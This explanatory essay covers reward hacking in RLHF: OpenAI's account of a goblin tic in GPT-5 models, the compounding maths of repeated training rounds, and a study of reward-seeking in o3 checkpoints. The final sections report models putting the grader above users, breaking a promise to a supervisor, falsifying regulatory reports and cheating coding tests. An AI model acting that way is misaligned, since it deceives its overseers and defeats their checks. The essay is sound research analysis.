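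Choosing when to stop requires some measure of true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes steering training towards policies on which the reward model is more accurate. The paper derives a link between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the objective around the final policy, and its method penalises large gradients to favour flat regions. In the paper's RLHF experiments, this raised the win rate according to a GPT judge. At the start of training, however, flatness slows progress, as Razin and colleagues showed.

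## The goblin habit in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, its staff found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, and it grew in GPT-5.5, which never offered the personality.

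### How OpenAI found the reward

OpenAI found the problem while investigating GPT-5.1's verbal tics, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. No evaluation or training metric had revealed it. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, to 2.75 times its earlier level, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. If a single round of KL-penalised training had caused the whole rise in "goblin", answers with the word would have needed a proxy reward only about β higher than answers without it.

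OpenAI was not especially alarmed until GPT-5.4, when users and employees noticed a bigger increase. This time it found that the mentions clustered among people who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. The personality's system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", partly explains this. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more often about fantasy games. The clustering alone therefore doesn't show that a reward caused the habit.

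Better evidence came from outputs the model produced during reinforcement learning. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher.

Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences in topic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word. Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. A researcher would have to replace only the creature word and score the answer again to separate the two effects. But the distinction matters little for predicting what training will do, because by the covariance identity, a word becomes more common if it correlates with high reward,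 whatever the reason.

OpenAI ran the audit itself and has not published the reward signal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets and doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without the signal, an experiment also missing from its accounts of the GPT-4o update.

### Answers without the personality prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. During training, creature words became more common both with and without that prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

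The exact solution of the KL-penalised problem rules out such transfer, because it reweights the responses to each prompt separately. If the reward does not depend on creature words when the Nerdy prompt is absent, their frequency there should stay the same. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a goblin metaphor more likely in one context can make it more likely in similar ones. Suppose training adds 1 to the log-odds of a creature word everywhere. A rate of 2% under the Nerdy prompt then rises to 5.3%, and a rate of 0.026% elsewhere rises to 0.071%. The two rates grow by nearly the same factor, as OpenAI observed.

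The KL penalty does little to prevent a change like this. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the rise from 0.026% to 0.071% is less than 0.00003. Unless some other reward counts against creature words, little in training brings their frequency back down.

A theorem that assumes one reward could still apply to the Nerdy personality if it treats the system prompt as part of the prompt x. The assumption of one prompt distribution is more of a problem, because a guarantee covers average reward over the training prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say whether Nerdy prompts were as rare in training as in ordinary use.

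Even when the prompts match, a rare habit can have little effect on an average. Suppose an unwanted creature word lowers true reward by 0.1 and appears in one answer in a thousand. The average loss is 0.0001, while with 100,000 comparisons the factor 1/√n in the bounds is about 0.003, before any constants. A policy can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still have a habit that many users notice.

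The same arithmetic would hide a rare habit that did real harm, unless the true reward assigned it a very large loss. The goblin mentions were mostly harmless, and anyone could count them with a keyword search. The mechanism was therefore unusually easy to trace, but the case gives almost no indication of how bad a less visible habit could become.

### How GPT-5.5 acquired the habit

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the outputs it produces during reinforcement learning. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word.

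GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The loop explains how a model could pick up the habit without receiving the Nerdy prompt from a user. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the examples earlier models had written, and it reports no version of GPT-5.5 trained without them, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

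OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. Removing the signal alone would not have been enough, because once the reference policy has the habit, a reward that is neutral about goblins does not change how often they appear.

A word filter misses any creature left off its list. OpenAI's search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Filtering words may also leave the overfamiliar style intact, much as correcting for length can leave other biases in place or strengthen them.

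OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, people noticed the instruction before OpenAI explained where the habit came from. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction.

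### Repeated rounds

Reusing outputs this way is common. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new responses, a reward model or AI judge scores them, and further training follows. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, on reasoning examples before training it by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The company then sampled the model's outputs, kept the good ones for supervised fine-tuning, and ran reinforcement learning again.

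Theorems about a fixed data source cover one such round. The formula for the optimal policy shows what can happen over several. Suppose that each round maximises the same proxy reward exactly, and that the resulting policy becomes the reference policy for the next round. The first round multiplies every response's probability by exp(r̂/β), before normalising. The second multiplies it by exp(r̂/β) again. After k rounds,

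π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(k·r̂(x, y)/β),

which is the policy that a single round would produce with a penalty of β/k. Each round stays close to its own starting point, but nothing limits the distance from the original model.

The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows the consequence. C has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward, and the original model gives it 2% of the time. With β = 0.1 in every round, the policy develops as follows:

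| Rounds | Equivalent single β | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2% | 0.743 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.033 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |

A developer who checked only the first three rounds would see steady improvement. Measuring the KL divergence from the original model, not just the previous one, would show how far the policy had moved.

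The calculation assumes that nobody corrects the reward between rounds. In the experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, collecting new comparisons in each round reduced overoptimisation, but the gold model that defined the true reward also supplied the labels. New labels would not help if the judge supplying them still rated answers higher for mentioning goblins.

Selecting outputs for fine-tuning also amplifies a habit, even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer samples two answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the higher score, and trains the next model to imitate the kept answers. If answers with the habit always score higher than answers without it, the share of answers with the habit rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)² in each round. Starting from 1%, it reaches 27% after five rounds and 92% after eight. If they score higher only 55% of the time, the share grows by about 10%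 a round while it is small, and doubles in about seven rounds.

Mixing in data that lack the habit can stop this growth. In the 55% case, such data must make up more than about 9% of each round's examples (1 − 1/1.1). If the habit always wins, they must make up more than half. A filter that removes the same fraction of the affected examples has nearly the same effect while the habit is rare.

Later reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit faster if the model already picked it up in fine-tuning, because policy gradients reinforce common responses faster than rare ones. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics, focusing on properties that a model acquires before reinforcement learning begins.

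### Which traits training favours

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers had mostly discussed these pressures qualitatively. The paper tests the framework across several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that.

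*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training, if the training is diverse enough.

A rough calculation, separate from both models, shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a local habit earns reward in only one environment, while a general strategy earns the same reward in all of them but starts out 10,000 times rarer. Training adds a total of 12 to the log-odds of anything that earns reward everywhere. With a single environment, the habit also gains 12 and stays 10,000 times as common as the strategy. If the same amount of training is split across ten environments, each local habit gains only 1.2, while the strategy still gains 12. The difference of 10.8 multiplies the strategy's relative frequency by about 49,000, making it about five times as common as each habit.

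This assumes that a local habit stays in the environment where it earns reward, but the goblin habit spread beyond that environment. The more that narrow habits spread through shared parameters, the less advantage a general strategy has over them.

### Reward-seeking in o3

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to follow its grader. Researchers can't tell this from a model's ordinary behaviour, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the full results.

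The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its grader rewards, the model puts the grader's preference above the users'. The documents described both preferences because a helpful model told only about the grader's might infer that users wanted the same thing.

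They applied this test to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing side was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The tendency to choose one side over the other changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

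A further experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards completion and leaders who want honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want completion. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second, while the late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time. The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

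The goblin habit looks more like a reflex that training strengthened than like reward-seeking. A reward-seeker with accurate beliefs would use creature words only under the Nerdy prompt, where they earned reward. The words spread to other answers, although a reward-seeker that was mistaken about its graders could also behave this way. The difference matters because filtering and retraining can remove a verbal tic, whereas Højmark and colleagues argue that training against a reward-seeker's bad behaviour may only teach it what the grader now rewards.

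To check the method, the researchers applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The method worked less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

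The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also mean the setup failed to change the model's beliefs in a usable way.
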